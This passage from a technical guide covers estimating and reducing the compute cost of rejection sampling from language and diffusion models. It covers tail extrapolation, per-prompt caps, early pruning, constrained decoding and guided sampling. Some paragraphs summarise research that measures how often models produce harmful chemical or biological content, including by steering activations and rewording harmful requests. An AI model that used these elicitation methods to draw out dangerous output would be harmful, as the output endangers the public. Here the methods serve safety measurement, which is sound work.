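The number of draws per accepted sample depends heavily on the shape of the reward distribution. The table gives this number for four distributions scaled to the same mean and standard deviation. The exponential distribution has a heavier upper tail than the normal, and Student's t with three degrees of freedom has a heavier one still, so very high rewards are more common under both. The uniform distribution has a maximum, so no draw from it can reach a threshold above that value.

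| Standard deviations above the mean | Normal | Exponential | Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 7.4 | 11 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 44 | 20 | 49 | impossible |
| 3 | 741 | 55 | 144 | impossible |
| 4 | 31,600 | 148 | 324 | impossible |
| 5 | 3.5 million | 403 | 618 | impossible |

With an exponential tail, each one-standard-deviation increase in the threshold multiplies the number of samples needed by the same factor, 2.7. With Student's t, the factor shrinks as the threshold rises. Under the uniform distribution, no sample can score more than 1.73 standard deviations above the mean. Many practical rewards also have a ceiling, including the share of unit tests passed and the sentiment score in the happy-endings task. If many samples score exactly at the ceiling, reaching it may take only a modest number of samples, but no number of samples will reach a higher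 threshold.

The three columns that allow a pass differ by a factor of about 2.5 at two standard deviations and by a factor of more than 200 at four. A pilot of a few hundred samples contains almost nothing beyond three standard deviations, so it can't show which column applies.

### Extrapolating to rare outputs

If no draws in the pilot pass the threshold, extrapolating from their rewards can still help the user estimate whether the full run would take ten thousand draws or ten billion. For this to work, the user needs to fit the tail of the reward distribution rather than the bulk.

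Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They gave language models many queries designed to elicit dangerous chemical or biological instructions, and computed the probability that the response to each query would contain a harmful keyword. They then used a pilot of m queries, with m from 100 to 1,000, to estimate the fraction of queries whose probability exceeded a threshold, in cases where that fraction was below 1/m. This has the same form as estimating an acceptance rate, with queries in place of draws and the keyword's probability in place of the reward.

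Their method uses only the ten highest values in the pilot. It puts the probabilities on a doubly logarithmic scale, plots the logarithm of the fraction of queries above each value, and extends a straight line through the ten points. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of six or seven. A log-normal curve fitted to all the pilot data was off by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000, mostly because it greatly underestimated how common the rare queries were.

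In another test, Jones and colleagues forecast the highest value among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but some misses were large enough to bring the average error to a factor of about 50. With only ten points, a different pilot could give a noticeably different line. The forecasts also assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the pilot.

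If the reward is normally distributed, extrapolating the log acceptance rate with a straight line underestimates the number of draws needed, because the logarithm of a normal tail curves downwards. A line through the top 1% and top 0.1% points of a normal distribution predicts about 15,500 draws for a threshold four standard deviations above the mean, half the true figure. The error grows as the threshold moves further beyond those points, so an extrapolated budget needs a wide margin.

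Research on much rarer events is less encouraging. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) fed random inputs to transformers of one, two and four layers and estimated how often a given token would be the model's top choice. They used about 4.3 billion runs per input distribution to establish the true probabilities, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. One simple method fitted a normal distribution to the margin between the target token's score and the highest score, then calculated the probability that the margin would reach zero. It did barely better than giving the same estimate for every token, even though Wu and Hilton had tuned its parameters on the true probabilities.

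Their best methods used importance sampling, which draws from a different distribution that makes the event common and then corrects for the change. For an acceptance rate, if q(y) is the probability of output y under a second model, the estimate from k draws is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{a(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,b(y_i).$$

As before, a is the base model's probability and b is 1 for a pass. A pass that the second model makes 100 times as likely as the base model does counts as a hundredth of a pass.

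Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found a weakness in that ranking. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which users would not know. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens because its search had found no input that produced them. Another of Wu and Hilton's methods, which recombines parts of the model's internal activations from different inputs, avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest events.

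Parulekar and Liu's own method splits one rare event into several more common ones. It finds activations that reach a modest score, varies them to find some that reach a higher one, and multiplies the success rates from all the steps. Its estimates centred more closely on the truth but varied more from token to token. The method requires assuming a distribution of activations, and during tuning, a normal distribution typically gave about five times the error of a heavier-tailed one.

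A user who overestimates p will run out of budget, and one who underestimates it may abandon a feasible job. An estimate of zero implies that the job is impossible, but the estimation method may have missed the passing outputs.

Importance sampling works better when the second model resembles the base model. Angell and colleagues estimated how often chat models give harmful answers to a fixed request. They made a less safe version of each model by adding a vector to its internal activations, then searched for the settings that gave the most stable estimates. With 1,000 draws per request, their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary draws, and 500 draws were enough for probabilities of around one in 10,000. The comparison provides little evidence about the method's accuracy at much smaller probabilities, because 10,000 ordinary draws can't measure those. The method also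 requires the model's weights.

Angell and colleagues also had another model reword each request 25 times. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated rate rose from about one in 7 million for the original wording to one in 700 for the most harmful rewording. An acceptance rate therefore applies only to the exact prompt used to estimate it, and even a small edit calls for a new pilot.

Together, these results support extrapolating one or two orders of magnitude beyond the pilot to decide whether a run is worth starting. A tenfold margin on either side of the estimate is reasonable. Once samples start to pass, counting them gives a more reliable estimate than any fitted curve. A pass-or-fail reward has no tail to fit, so the user needs either importance sampling or a graded substitute, such as the share of tests passed.

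### Converting draws to compute

Let G be the cost of generating one sample and S the cost of scoring it. The loop pays both on every draw, so the average cost of an accepted sample is

$$\frac{G+S}{p}.$$

For a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, G is about 2 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. An 8-billion-parameter model uses about 1.6 × 10¹³ operations to write 1,000 tokens. At an acceptance rate of 1%, each accepted text takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ operations on average.

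For a mixture-of-experts model, the rule should count only the active parameters, because the model uses only part of its network for each token. Very long texts take more compute than the rule predicts, because the work of relating each token to all the earlier ones grows with length. The model also has to read the prompt, but it can do this once and reuse the result for every draw. For a diffusion model, G is the compute for one pass through the network times the number of denoising steps.

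S varies far more than G. Comparing a final answer with a known one takes almost no computation. A reward model the same size as the generator needs about as many operations to read a text as the generator needed to write it, but it finishes sooner because it processes all the tokens at once. Physical simulation can take much longer. Suppose a design takes one second to generate and ten minutes to simulate, and 4.3% of designs pass. Each accepted design then takes, on average, about 23 seconds of generation and nearly four hours of simulation. A faster generator would barely shorten this job, but a quick check that removes hopeless candidates before simulation could shorten it a lot.

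Agents that operate a computer fall somewhere in between, because every attempt needs a machine to run on. In *EvoCUA*, Xue, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave each attempt its own virtual machine and ran a small program at the end to check whether the task was complete. Each draw then uses virtual machine time as well as model tokens.

### Waiting time

Draws are independent, so they can run in parallel. This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total compute, and may increase it. With p = 0.01 and one draw at a time, the first pass arrives after 100 rounds on average. With 100 draws per round, the average falls to 1.6 rounds, but the total rises to 158 draws because the last round continues after its first pass. With 299 draws per round, one round is enough 95% of the time, and the average total is 315 draws. When many accepted samples are needed, the extra compute is negligible because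 at most one round is partly wasted.

The number of machines therefore usually limits how short the wait can be. Xue and colleagues built a system that could run more than 100,000 virtual machines at once and start tens of thousands within a minute. At that scale, even an acceptance rate of one in 10,000 would produce about ten passes in the time of a single attempt, although each pass would still require about 10,000 attempts.

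Parallel sampling can bias the kept samples toward short outputs. If the user keeps the first passing sample to finish, short outputs are overrepresented relative to the accepted distribution because they finish sooner. To avoid this, the user can number the draws when they start and, once one passes, wait for every lower-numbered draw to finish, then keep the passing sample with the lowest number.

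### When prompts have different acceptance rates

A language model usually has a different acceptance rate for each prompt, and averaging the rates can badly underestimate the number of draws needed. Suppose that half the prompts have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.001. The easy prompts take 2 draws on average and the hard ones take 1,000, so getting one accepted sample for every prompt takes an average of 501 draws per prompt. Using the average p, which is about 0.25, would give an estimate of only four.

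Both figures are correct, but they apply to different ways of collecting samples. If the user draws equally from every prompt and pools whatever passes, each accepted sample takes four draws on average, but almost all the accepted samples come from easy prompts. If every prompt needs its own accepted sample, the expected number of draws per prompt is the average of 1/p, which depends mostly on the hardest prompts.

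Real prompt sets often include some prompts with extremely low success rates. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests that models had attempted many times. On any one prompt, the probability of having no success after k attempts falls exponentially with k. Averaged over all prompts, it often fell much more slowly, following a power law, k⁻ᵇ, because a few very hard prompts are enough to slow the average. They proved that the average follows this power law when the density of prompts with success rate p behaves like pᵇ⁻¹ near zero and, under mild conditions, only then.

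The average number of draws needed to get one accepted sample per prompt is the average of 1/p, which involves the integral of pᵇ⁻² and is infinite when b is 1 or less. This happens even when acceptance rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with an average of 50%. In that case, a fraction 1/(k+1) of the prompts still has no accepted sample after k draws each, so the average wait for the first pass is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. Any actual list of prompts has a finite average if every prompt can pass, but the average tends to climb as the list gets longer. A pilot on 50 prompts may therefore greatly underestimate the draws needed per prompt for 5,000.

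It is more useful to estimate how many prompts will have at least one passing sample after a given number of draws. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) showed how to use a small pilot to predict pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples succeeds, averaged over prompts. The usual approach plots pass@k for small k on logarithmic axes and extends a straight line. The researchers criticise it because the points all come from the same draws, differ in precision, and may not have reached the region where a power law holds.

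Their alternative models the spread of success rates with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The user finds the α and β that make the pilot's counts of passes and attempts most probable. The predicted share of prompts with no pass after k draws is then

$$\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+k)}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where B is the beta function. With pilots of 10,000 draws in total, these predictions came much closer than the older methods to results from 10,000 draws *per problem*.

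Kazdan and colleagues also recommend spending most of the pilot on the hardest prompts. When k is large, learning whether a prompt's rate is 25% or 75% barely changes the estimate of pass@k. For a related, simpler estimator, they derive an ideal number of draws proportional to √(p(1−p)²ᵏ⁻¹), which is greatest at p = 1/(2k). A pilot meant to predict results at 100 draws per prompt should therefore concentrate on prompts with rates around 0.5%. In simulations, this allocation helped greatly when a few hard prompts were mixed with many easy ones. On real data, the researchers found it hard to separate the benefit of the allocation from that of the beta model.

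The beta model gives no prompt a rate of exactly zero, so it predicts that every prompt will eventually pass, although some may never pass. It can also fit badly when the prompts form separate clusters, as in the example with rates of 0.5 and 0.001.

### Capping the draws per prompt

Since a few prompts could consume the whole budget, most projects cap the number of draws per prompt at some K. A prompt with acceptance rate p then yields an accepted sample with probability 1 − (1−p)ᴷ and uses (1 − (1−p)ᴷ)/p draws on average. The average number of draws per accepted sample is therefore 1/p whatever the cap, so a cap saves compute only by collecting fewer samples from hard prompts.

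In the example with two kinds of prompt, a cap of 100 draws per prompt reduces the average from 501 draws to 49. It also loses 90% of the hard prompts, so about 91% of the accepted samples come from easy ones. A cap of 3,000 would keep 95% of the hard prompts but lower the average only to 476 draws.

One way to choose K is to set the lowest acceptance rate the user will tolerate. If the user will make at most 1,000 draws per accepted sample, that rate is 0.001, and by the rule of three a cap of 3,000 draws yields at least one accepted sample for 95% of prompts at that rate. This is cautious because the user drops a prompt only after good evidence that its acceptance rate is too low.

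A fitted beta distribution gives a more efficient stopping rule. After k failures on a prompt, the estimated probability that the next draw passes is α/(α+β+k). If another accepted sample is worth v draws, the user stops when this probability falls below 1/v. For example, if acceptance rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that α = β = 1, and v is 200, the user stops after about 200 failures.

Many projects raise the cap in stages instead. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses rounds of 2, 10 and 100 draws per mathematics problem, and only problems still without a correct answer go on to the next round. Easy problems finish early, each round can run in parallel, and no problem gets more than 112 draws. Xue and colleagues use a similar series of increasing budgets for computer tasks, with a required pass rate that falls as the budget rises. A task gets the smallest budget at which its observed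 pass rate meets the requirement, so tasks the agent already handles well use little compute.

A cap on attempts biases the collection against hard prompts, which are more likely to be missing, though it does not bias the samples within a prompt. *DART-Math* (2024) examined a widely used set of mathematics solutions that earlier researchers had produced by rejection sampling. The hardest of five difficulty levels had the most problems originally, but over half of them had no solution in the final set, and the level supplied only 10.5% of the solutions. Most of the missing problems were probably solvable, since DeepSeekMath models, given enough attempts, found a correct answer to more than 99% of MATH500, a collection of 500 similar problems.

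A cap also makes the reported average number of draws too low if it covers only successful prompts. *Easier to Judge than to Find* (2026) describes a system that tries random sets of worked examples for a query until a learned judge accepts one. In one group of difficult queries, the average was 4.8 attempts, excluding the 14.3% of queries that ran out of attempts. The paper rightly reports both figures, because the average alone can be badly misleading. With p = 0.001 and a cap of 100, successful prompts take about 50 draws on average, a twentieth of the 1,000 actually needed per accepted sample. For prompts with the same acceptance rate, dividing *all* draws, including those for failed prompts, by the number of accepted samples gives the correct average.

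For some purposes the missing prompts matter most. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted correct solutions to problems that a model almost never solves, defined as those with a pass@512 close to zero. They sampled until they had one correct solution per problem, which took 1/p draws on average. By the rule of three, 512 failures put p below about 0.6%, so such a problem takes at least 170 draws on average and may take many thousands. They also note that capping the number of attempts at R keeps the collected solutions' divergence from the base model on the order of ln R. This agrees with the formula ln(1/p), since prompts with rates far below 1/R rarely yield a solution before the cap.

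### Targets other than a threshold

The same budgeting applies to any target distribution sampled by rejection. The acceptance rate is 1/M, where M is the largest density ratio, meaning the largest ratio of an output's probability under the target to its probability under the base model. For soft acceptance in the four-output example, output D has the largest ratio because its probability rises from 0.05 to 0.29, which gives the 5.9 draws per kept sample.

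Block and Polyanskiy (2023) show in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* that the probability of n draws yielding no accepted sample is at most e^(−n/M). About 3M draws are therefore enough for a 95% chance of success, which matches the rule of three.

For some targets, M is infinite or impractically large, often because of a few outputs that hardly matter. Suppose the base model's rewards follow a standard normal distribution and the target shifts them up by two standard deviations, as an exponential tilt with α = 0.5 does. The density ratio at reward r is then e^(2r−2), which grows without limit, so no finite M works and exact rejection by this rule is impossible.

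Approximate rejection ignores the region where the ratio exceeds some chosen M. The error is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. In the example, removing the top 1% of the target leaves an error of 0.01 and a largest ratio of 775, so each accepted sample takes about 780 draws. Removing the top 5% reduces the largest ratio to 198. Both cuts remove the samples with the highest rewards, which may be the ones the user wanted.

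Block and Polyanskiy proved how many draws are enough when the user knows only a summary of the difference between the two distributions. For an acceptable error ε, about e^(KL/ε) draws suffice if the summary is the KL divergence, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. About χ²/ε suffice if it is the chi-squared divergence, which is the target's average density ratio minus one. They also proved that these figures are close to the best possible in the worst case. A limit on the total variation distance alone doesn't guarantee that any number of draws will be enough, because the target could include outputs that the base model never produces.

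These worst-case figures can be far higher than the number of draws actually needed. In the shifted normal example with ε = 0.01, the chi-squared figure is about 5,400 draws and the KL figure is e²⁰⁰, but truncation needs fewer than 800. A small KL divergence is therefore a poor basis for a budget, and the density ratios are much more informative when the user can compute them.

Approximate rejection sampling saves few draws when the target is a reward threshold, because every passing output has the same ratio of target to proposal probability, 1/p, so there are no extreme ratios to cut off. The only way to use fewer draws is to accept a higher chance that none of them passes. With p = 0.01, a 50% chance of at least one pass takes 69 draws, and a 95% chance takes 299.

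For language models, the required M also varies by prompt. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) adapts Block and Polyanskiy's bound to this case. The error for each prompt comes partly from density ratios above the chosen M and partly from the chance that all N draws are rejected. Raising M reduces the first source of error but requires more draws to limit the second, so using the same setting for every prompt will waste draws on some and be inaccurate on others.

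## Reducing waste without changing the weights

If the estimated compute budget is too high, the user can often reduce it without training a new model. The methods below differ in how much compute they use per accepted sample. Some leave the distribution of accepted samples unchanged, while others alter it to save compute. With any of them, the user can still check each finished sample against the threshold and keep only those that pass.

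### Keep every scored sample

Storing every output with its reward, including the failures, lets the user reuse them when the threshold or reward function changes. If the threshold rises, the stored samples that reach the new one already follow the new accepted distribution. For example, if 10,000 draws yielded 100 accepted samples and one draw in 1,000 reaches the stricter threshold, about ten of those 100 samples are still usable. If the threshold falls, some of the earlier failures now pass. If the reward function changes, the user has to score the samples again but not generate them again.

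Storage is rarely an obstacle for text. A 1,000-token text takes about 4 kilobytes, so a million take about 4 gigabytes. The stored samples are valid only for the same model, prompt and sampling settings. If the original run stopped at its m-th pass, the last draw always has a high reward, which introduces a small bias. Leaving out that draw before lowering the threshold removes the bias.

### Stop weak candidates early

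Sometimes a partial sample is already certain to fail. In Thiel and colleagues' plasmid task, a repeat of 50 base pairs cannot disappear as the sequence grows, so the generator could stop as soon as one appears. This saves the remaining tokens and loses no passing samples, so the accepted distribution stays the same. Running a quick test before a slow one can also save time without changing that distribution, provided every sample that fails the quick test would also fail the slow one.

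Stopping a sample because it will *probably* fail saves more, but loses some samples that would have passed. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, developed a version for best-of-n:

1. Start a very large batch of responses, perhaps 5,000, on one graphics processor (GPU).
2. When its memory is nearly full, score the unfinished responses with the reward model.
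3. Stop the lowest-scoring fraction, such as half, and continue the rest.
4. Repeat until the remaining responses are complete, then return the one with the highest reward.

In one example, 1,000 responses to a prompt were scored after 256 tokens and again at the end. Stopping every response whose 256-token score was below the eventual winner's would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens without losing the winner. That cut-off can't be known until the winner is known, so the method stops a fixed fraction of responses instead.

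On a single GPU, Speculative Rejection reached rewards for which best-of-n needed 16 to 32 GPUs, in a similar time. Part of this gain comes from using memory that best-of-n leaves empty early in generation, so the amount of arithmetic doesn't necessarily fall by the same factor. When GPT-4-Turbo compared each method's responses with those from best-of-120, the win rates varied by model. On Llama-3-8B, Speculative Rejection won 74% of comparisons and best-of-3,840 won 59%. On Mistral-7B, Speculative Rejection won 69% and best-of-3,840 won 76%.

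#### A worked example

The better a partial score predicts the final score, the fewer passing samples an early cut loses. In *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025) give a simple model in which each token adds an independent amount to the reward. In this model, the correlation between the score after τ tokens and the final score after L tokens is √(τ/L), or 0.5 a quarter of the way through.

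Suppose texts are 1,000 tokens long, one in 100 passes, and partial and final scores follow a joint normal distribution with this correlation. The user starts 10,000 texts, scores them after 250 tokens and finishes only the top fifth. This takes 4 million tokens instead of 10 million. About 100 of the texts would have passed if all had been finished, and the cut loses 29 of them. Each accepted text takes about 56,000 tokens, down from 100,000.

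| Tokens before the cut | Share of texts finished | Passing texts lost | Tokens per accepted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | all | 0% | 100,000 |
| 250 | half | 6.5% | 67,000 |
| 250 | a fifth | 29% | 56,000 |
| 250 | a tenth | 48% | 62,000 |
| 500 | a fifth | 8% | 65,000 |

Finishing only a tenth of the texts raises the compute per accepted text again, because it discards too many texts that would have passed. The figures leave out the compute used to score the unfinished texts, which reduces the saving if the reward model is large.

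Discarding low-scoring partial texts reduces the compute per accepted sample only if the share of passing samples kept is greater than the share of compute still used. If the partial score were unrelated to the final one, finishing a fifth of the texts would keep a fifth of the passing samples but use 40% of the compute, doubling the compute per accepted sample.

#### What tests of early stopping found

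A method can therefore use far fewer tokens in total but more per accepted sample. In *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning*, Bi, Luo and colleagues (2026) started 64 attempts at each problem, scored them after 2,048 tokens and finished the best eight. With GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, their best method reduced tokens by 72% and raised the share of correct answers among the finished attempts from 71% to 75%.

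This method is inefficient for collecting correct solutions. The full run produced about 45 correct solutions per problem, at 15,000 tokens each, while the shortened run produced about six, at 32,000 tokens each. Even where correct answers were rarest, at 15% of attempts, the number of tokens used per correct solution rose from about 89,000 to 150,000. Bi and colleagues wanted a few good attempts from which to choose an answer by vote, and the method worked well for that purpose. Someone collecting correct solutions would need to cut less aggressively or have a task where correct attempts are much rarer.

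Results also depend on the signal used to select attempts. On the same competition problems, Bi and colleagues tried selecting by the similarity of the attempts' texts, by a separate judge model and by the generator's own confidence. None of these beat the 71% expected from dropping attempts at random. Their best method used a small trained module that reads the generator's internal state and leaves its original weights unchanged. Training the module required sampling many continuations of each unfinished attempt, for instance 32, to estimate how often that attempt would succeed.

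Cheshmi and colleagues report better predictions over shorter stretches. They applied a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, to partially written steps. The correlation between the partial and complete step scores was above 0.78 after 32 tokens and above 0.9 after 64. In their search procedure, stopping weak candidates partway through a step reduced arithmetic operations by a factor of 1.4 to 9 with similar accuracy. But predicting the score of a single step is easier than predicting whether a whole solution will be right.

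They also prove that the probability of dropping the best of N candidates is at most (N−1)·exp(−Δ²/4σ²), where Δ is the smallest expected gap in partial score between the best candidate and any other, and σ measures the noise. With 64 candidates, the bound is below 1% if Δ is 6σ, but above 100%, and so useless, if Δ is 4σ. In a large batch, the second-best candidate usually scores close to the best, so the bound will seldom help much.

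Each denoising step in a diffusion model already yields an estimate of the finished image, so a partial score needs no extra passes through the generator. The method in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (2026) scores these estimates and drops the weakest candidates as it goes. In an example from *Early Estimation of Language to Latent Alignment in Diffusion Models* (2025), two images take 50 steps each, and dropping one halfway reduces the total from 100 steps to 75.

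Early stopping changes the distribution of accepted samples. With a fixed cut-off for the partial score, accepted samples follow the base model's distribution conditioned on both a good start and a passing result. This excludes solutions that start badly but would have recovered and passed.

### Remember prefixes that cannot succeed

Ordinary rejection sampling can make the same mistake over and over. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, avoid this by recording failed beginnings and removing their probability from later draws. Their method, CARS, works as follows:

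1. Draw a text token by token. At each position, a checker lists every next token that would make a valid text impossible.
2. Record each of these dead ends in a tree of prefixes.
3. For every prefix u in the tree, calculate v(u), the base model's probability of continuing from u without hitting a recorded dead end.
4. Keep the text if it is valid.
5. In the next draw, choose token t after prefix u with probability P(t | u)·v(ut)/v(u), where P is the base model's probability, and repeat from step 1.

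Removing dead ends, which lead only to invalid texts, doesn't change the accepted distribution, because it increases the probability of every valid text by the same factor.

One failed draw can remove a lot of probability. In Parys and colleagues' example, valid texts are sums of the digits 0 and 1, such as 0+1, and the model writes 0++. Older adaptive methods record only that 0++ is invalid, which removes 0.09 of the probability. CARS also records every forbidden first token and every forbidden token after 0, removing about 0.64 in total. This makes the acceptance rate 2.8 times as high as before, compared with 1.1 times for the older methods. CARS also removes probability after successful draws, because the checker finds forbidden alternatives along those paths.

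A more common approach, greedy constrained decoding, blocks invalid tokens as the model writes. Nearly every output is valid, but their distribution is wrong. Suppose a model starts with A or B equally often, and goes on to write a valid text 90% of the time after A and 10% after B. Then 90% of accepted samples should start with A. Greedy decoding starts with A only half the time, because it allows both first tokens as long as each can lead to a valid text. CARS moves towards the correct 90% as it finds openings that cannot lead to a valid text, and discards any invalid texts it still generates.

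Parys and colleagues tested the methods by having Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write molecules from three chemical classes in a standard text notation. They counted how many draws it took to get 100 different molecules that satisfied a grammar for the class.

| Method | Draws for 100 molecules | Share that chemistry software could read |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rejection | 793 | 85% |
| Older adaptive rejection | 220 | 87% |
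| CARS | 183 | 87% |
| Greedy constrained decoding | 100 | 70% |

CARS needed less than a quarter as many draws as plain rejection, although the older adaptive method had already achieved most of that reduction. Each run stopped at 1,000 draws, so the figure for plain rejection may be too low. Greedy decoding is the most efficient way to get readable molecules, at 1.4 draws each against 2.1 for CARS, but CARS is worth the extra draws when the sample has to represent what the model would naturally produce.

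The advantage over the older method was larger for writing XML files for software testing. CARS produced 100 valid files in 440 draws, while neither plain rejection nor the older adaptive method reached 100 in 2,000. But on one SQL task, no exact method reached 100 valid files within that limit with the two Qwen models.

CARS needs a constraint that a program can check on a prefix, because it may remove a prefix only if no continuation could pass. A grammar allows this. Kim and colleagues' requirement that a passage contain "amazing" mostly does not, because the word could still appear at the end. CARS could then remove only nearly complete failures, each of which has a tiny probability. A learned reward has the same problem unless the user can prove an upper limit on the final score from the text so far. The user must also be able to change the token probabilities during generation, which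 many commercial interfaces don't allow.

If checking every position takes too much computation, the user can skip some and the result will still be exact. The tree is valid for a single prompt, so it helps most when the user wants many samples from that prompt. Parys and colleagues also prove that, on average, later draws remove no more probability than earlier ones. Once the gains become small, the user can stop updating the tree and keep sampling from it.

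### Draw from a better proposal and correct for it

The candidates need not come from the base model. A prompt that steers the model towards the constraint can raise the acceptance rate, but simply filtering its outputs gives the wrong distribution. Quasi-rejection sampling, which Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, can correct for part or all of the difference. If q(y) is the new proposal's probability for output y, the user keeps y with probability

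$$\min\!\left(1,\;\frac{a(y)\,b(y)}{\beta\,q(y)}\right),$$

where a is the base model's probability, b is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and β is a number that the user chooses. The method is exact if β is at least as large as the highest ratio of a(y)b(y) to q(y). A smaller β accepts more samples but distorts the distribution.

In the earlier four-output model with a threshold of 2, the base model returns C with probability 0.15 and D with probability 0.05, so the accepted samples should be 75% C and 25% D. If a prompt raises these probabilities to 0.2 and 0.4, the highest ratio of base to prompted probability is 0.15/0.2 = 0.75, for C.

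| Method | Draws per accepted sample | Share of C | Share of D | Total variation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter the base model | 5 | 75% | 25% | 0 |
| Prompted, β = 0.75 | 3.75 | 75% | 25% | 0 |
| Prompted, β = 0.375 | 3 | 60% | 40% | 0.15 |
| Filter the prompted model | 1.7 | 33% | 67% | 0.42 |

The prompt raises the rate of passing outputs from 20% to 60%. An exact correction removes most of that gain, because the prompt over-represents one passing output relative to the base model. A good proposal should produce many passing outputs and keep their relative frequencies close to the base model's.

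Eikema and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, requiring each text to contain "Wikileaks". Filtering the base model's output accepted about one text in 10,000. Prompting the model gave various trade-offs between speed and accuracy, some much better than others. The best proposal was a fine-tuned model, which reached a very small error at a higher acceptance rate than plain filtering.

The method can also target proportions. Another test aimed for biographies of scientists, with half of them about women. Of the fine-tuned proposal's outputs, 69% were about scientists and 27% were about women. Accepting one draw in ten raised these figures to 99.7% and 44.8%, and accepting one in 1,000 raised them to 99.8% and 49.5%. Most of the improvement was therefore achieved at the one-in-ten rate, which requires far fewer draws.

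Eikema and colleagues prove that the total variation error is at most the share of the target distribution where the ratio exceeds β. The user can estimate this share from the proposal's samples. The estimate may be too low if the proposal almost never produces some kinds of passing output, because few of them will appear in the samples. The method also requires the probability of each full output under both models.

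### Steer the sample during generation

Guidance uses the reward to change each candidate during generation, and can reach rewards that independent draws almost never reach. The methods described so far either generate candidates independently of the reward or use it only to stop generation early.

Yeh, Lee and Chen (2025), in *Training-Free Diffusion Model Alignment with Sampling Demons*, do this for image models by choosing the random noise that the sampler adds at each step:

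1. Draw several random noises, typically 16, and take a trial step with each.
2. Quickly finish the image from each trial and score it.
3. Give above-average noises a positive weight and below-average ones a negative weight, which reverses their direction.
4. Combine the weighted noises, rescale the result to the usual length and take the real step with it.

The reward needs no gradient, so it can come from a commercial model or a person choosing between images. But a run with 64 steps and 16 noises at each step requires scoring about 1,000 trial images to produce one final image.

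Yeh and colleagues report average aesthetic scores well above 8.0 with guidance, compared with upper limits for best-of-n of about 6.5 with the image model Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 7 with its larger successor, SDXL. The two methods used different amounts of compute. Guidance took 79 minutes per image with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 189 minutes with SDXL, while best-of-n reached its limit of 6.5 in a little over ten minutes, after scoring 800 images.

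When both methods had 18 minutes per image, guidance scored 7.35 and best-of-n scored 6.32. On another reward, PickScore, with SDXL and 1,440 scored images for each method, guidance reached 0.253 and best-of-n reached 0.243. Guidance therefore has a real advantage, but it is about half as large as in the headline figures.

Extra time would probably not have closed the gap. Ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.4 images had a standard deviation of 0.56 points, so if scores follow a normal distribution, extending best-of-n from 10 to 79 minutes would add only about 0.3 points. Which method is faster depends on the threshold. An ordinary image took five seconds and the shortest guided runs took five minutes, so rejection sampling is faster when more than about one image in 60 passes.

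Guided images follow a different distribution from the images that rejection sampling accepts, and they can score higher on the reward without improving on other measures. When Yeh and colleagues guided images by aesthetic score, the images averaged −0.03 on ImageReward, a separate measure trained on human preferences, which was no better than the unguided average of zero.

Search methods generate several continuations and keep the most promising. *Designing Cell-Type-Specific Regulatory DNA with Guided Discrete Diffusion* (2026) scores a rough one-step completion of each candidate DNA sequence and keeps the best candidates. At early steps, these scores were only weakly related to the scores from full runs, so pruning early is risky here. The relationship was stronger at later steps.

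*Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* (2026) drops weak attempts at a problem and replaces them with new branches from good ones, reusing the computation for the shared text. This saved a smaller share of time than of tokens, because a larger share of the remaining attempts were long. Branches that share a beginning are not independent, so ten of them give less variety than ten separate accepted samples.

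Resampling methods generate a group of partial outputs in parallel, then resample them in proportion to estimated weights, which copies promising ones and drops others. The distribution of the outputs approaches the correct one as the group grows, but it can be far off when the group is small. In Parys and colleagues' molecule test, a resampling method with groups of ten used 1,000 draws to produce 100 molecules, while plain rejection used 793.

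### Show the model its own good answers

A language model can also learn from earlier successes included in its prompt. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (Yu, Di and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that adds each answer scoring above a threshold to the prompt before drawing the next one. After a fixed number of draws, the method returns the answer with the highest reward.

One explanation for why an accepted answer in the prompt helps treats the model as a mixture of several writers. A good answer is evidence that a good writer is writing, and the model continues in that writer's style. Suppose a good writer supplies 10% of the model's answers and passes half the time, while a poor one supplies the other 90% and passes 1% of the time. The initial acceptance rate is 5.9%. Once a passing answer is in the prompt, the probability that the good writer produces the next answer rises to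 85%, and the acceptance rate rises to 42.5%. The first accepted sample therefore takes 17 draws on average, and the second takes fewer than three. If all the writers were equally good, earlier answers would not raise the acceptance rate.

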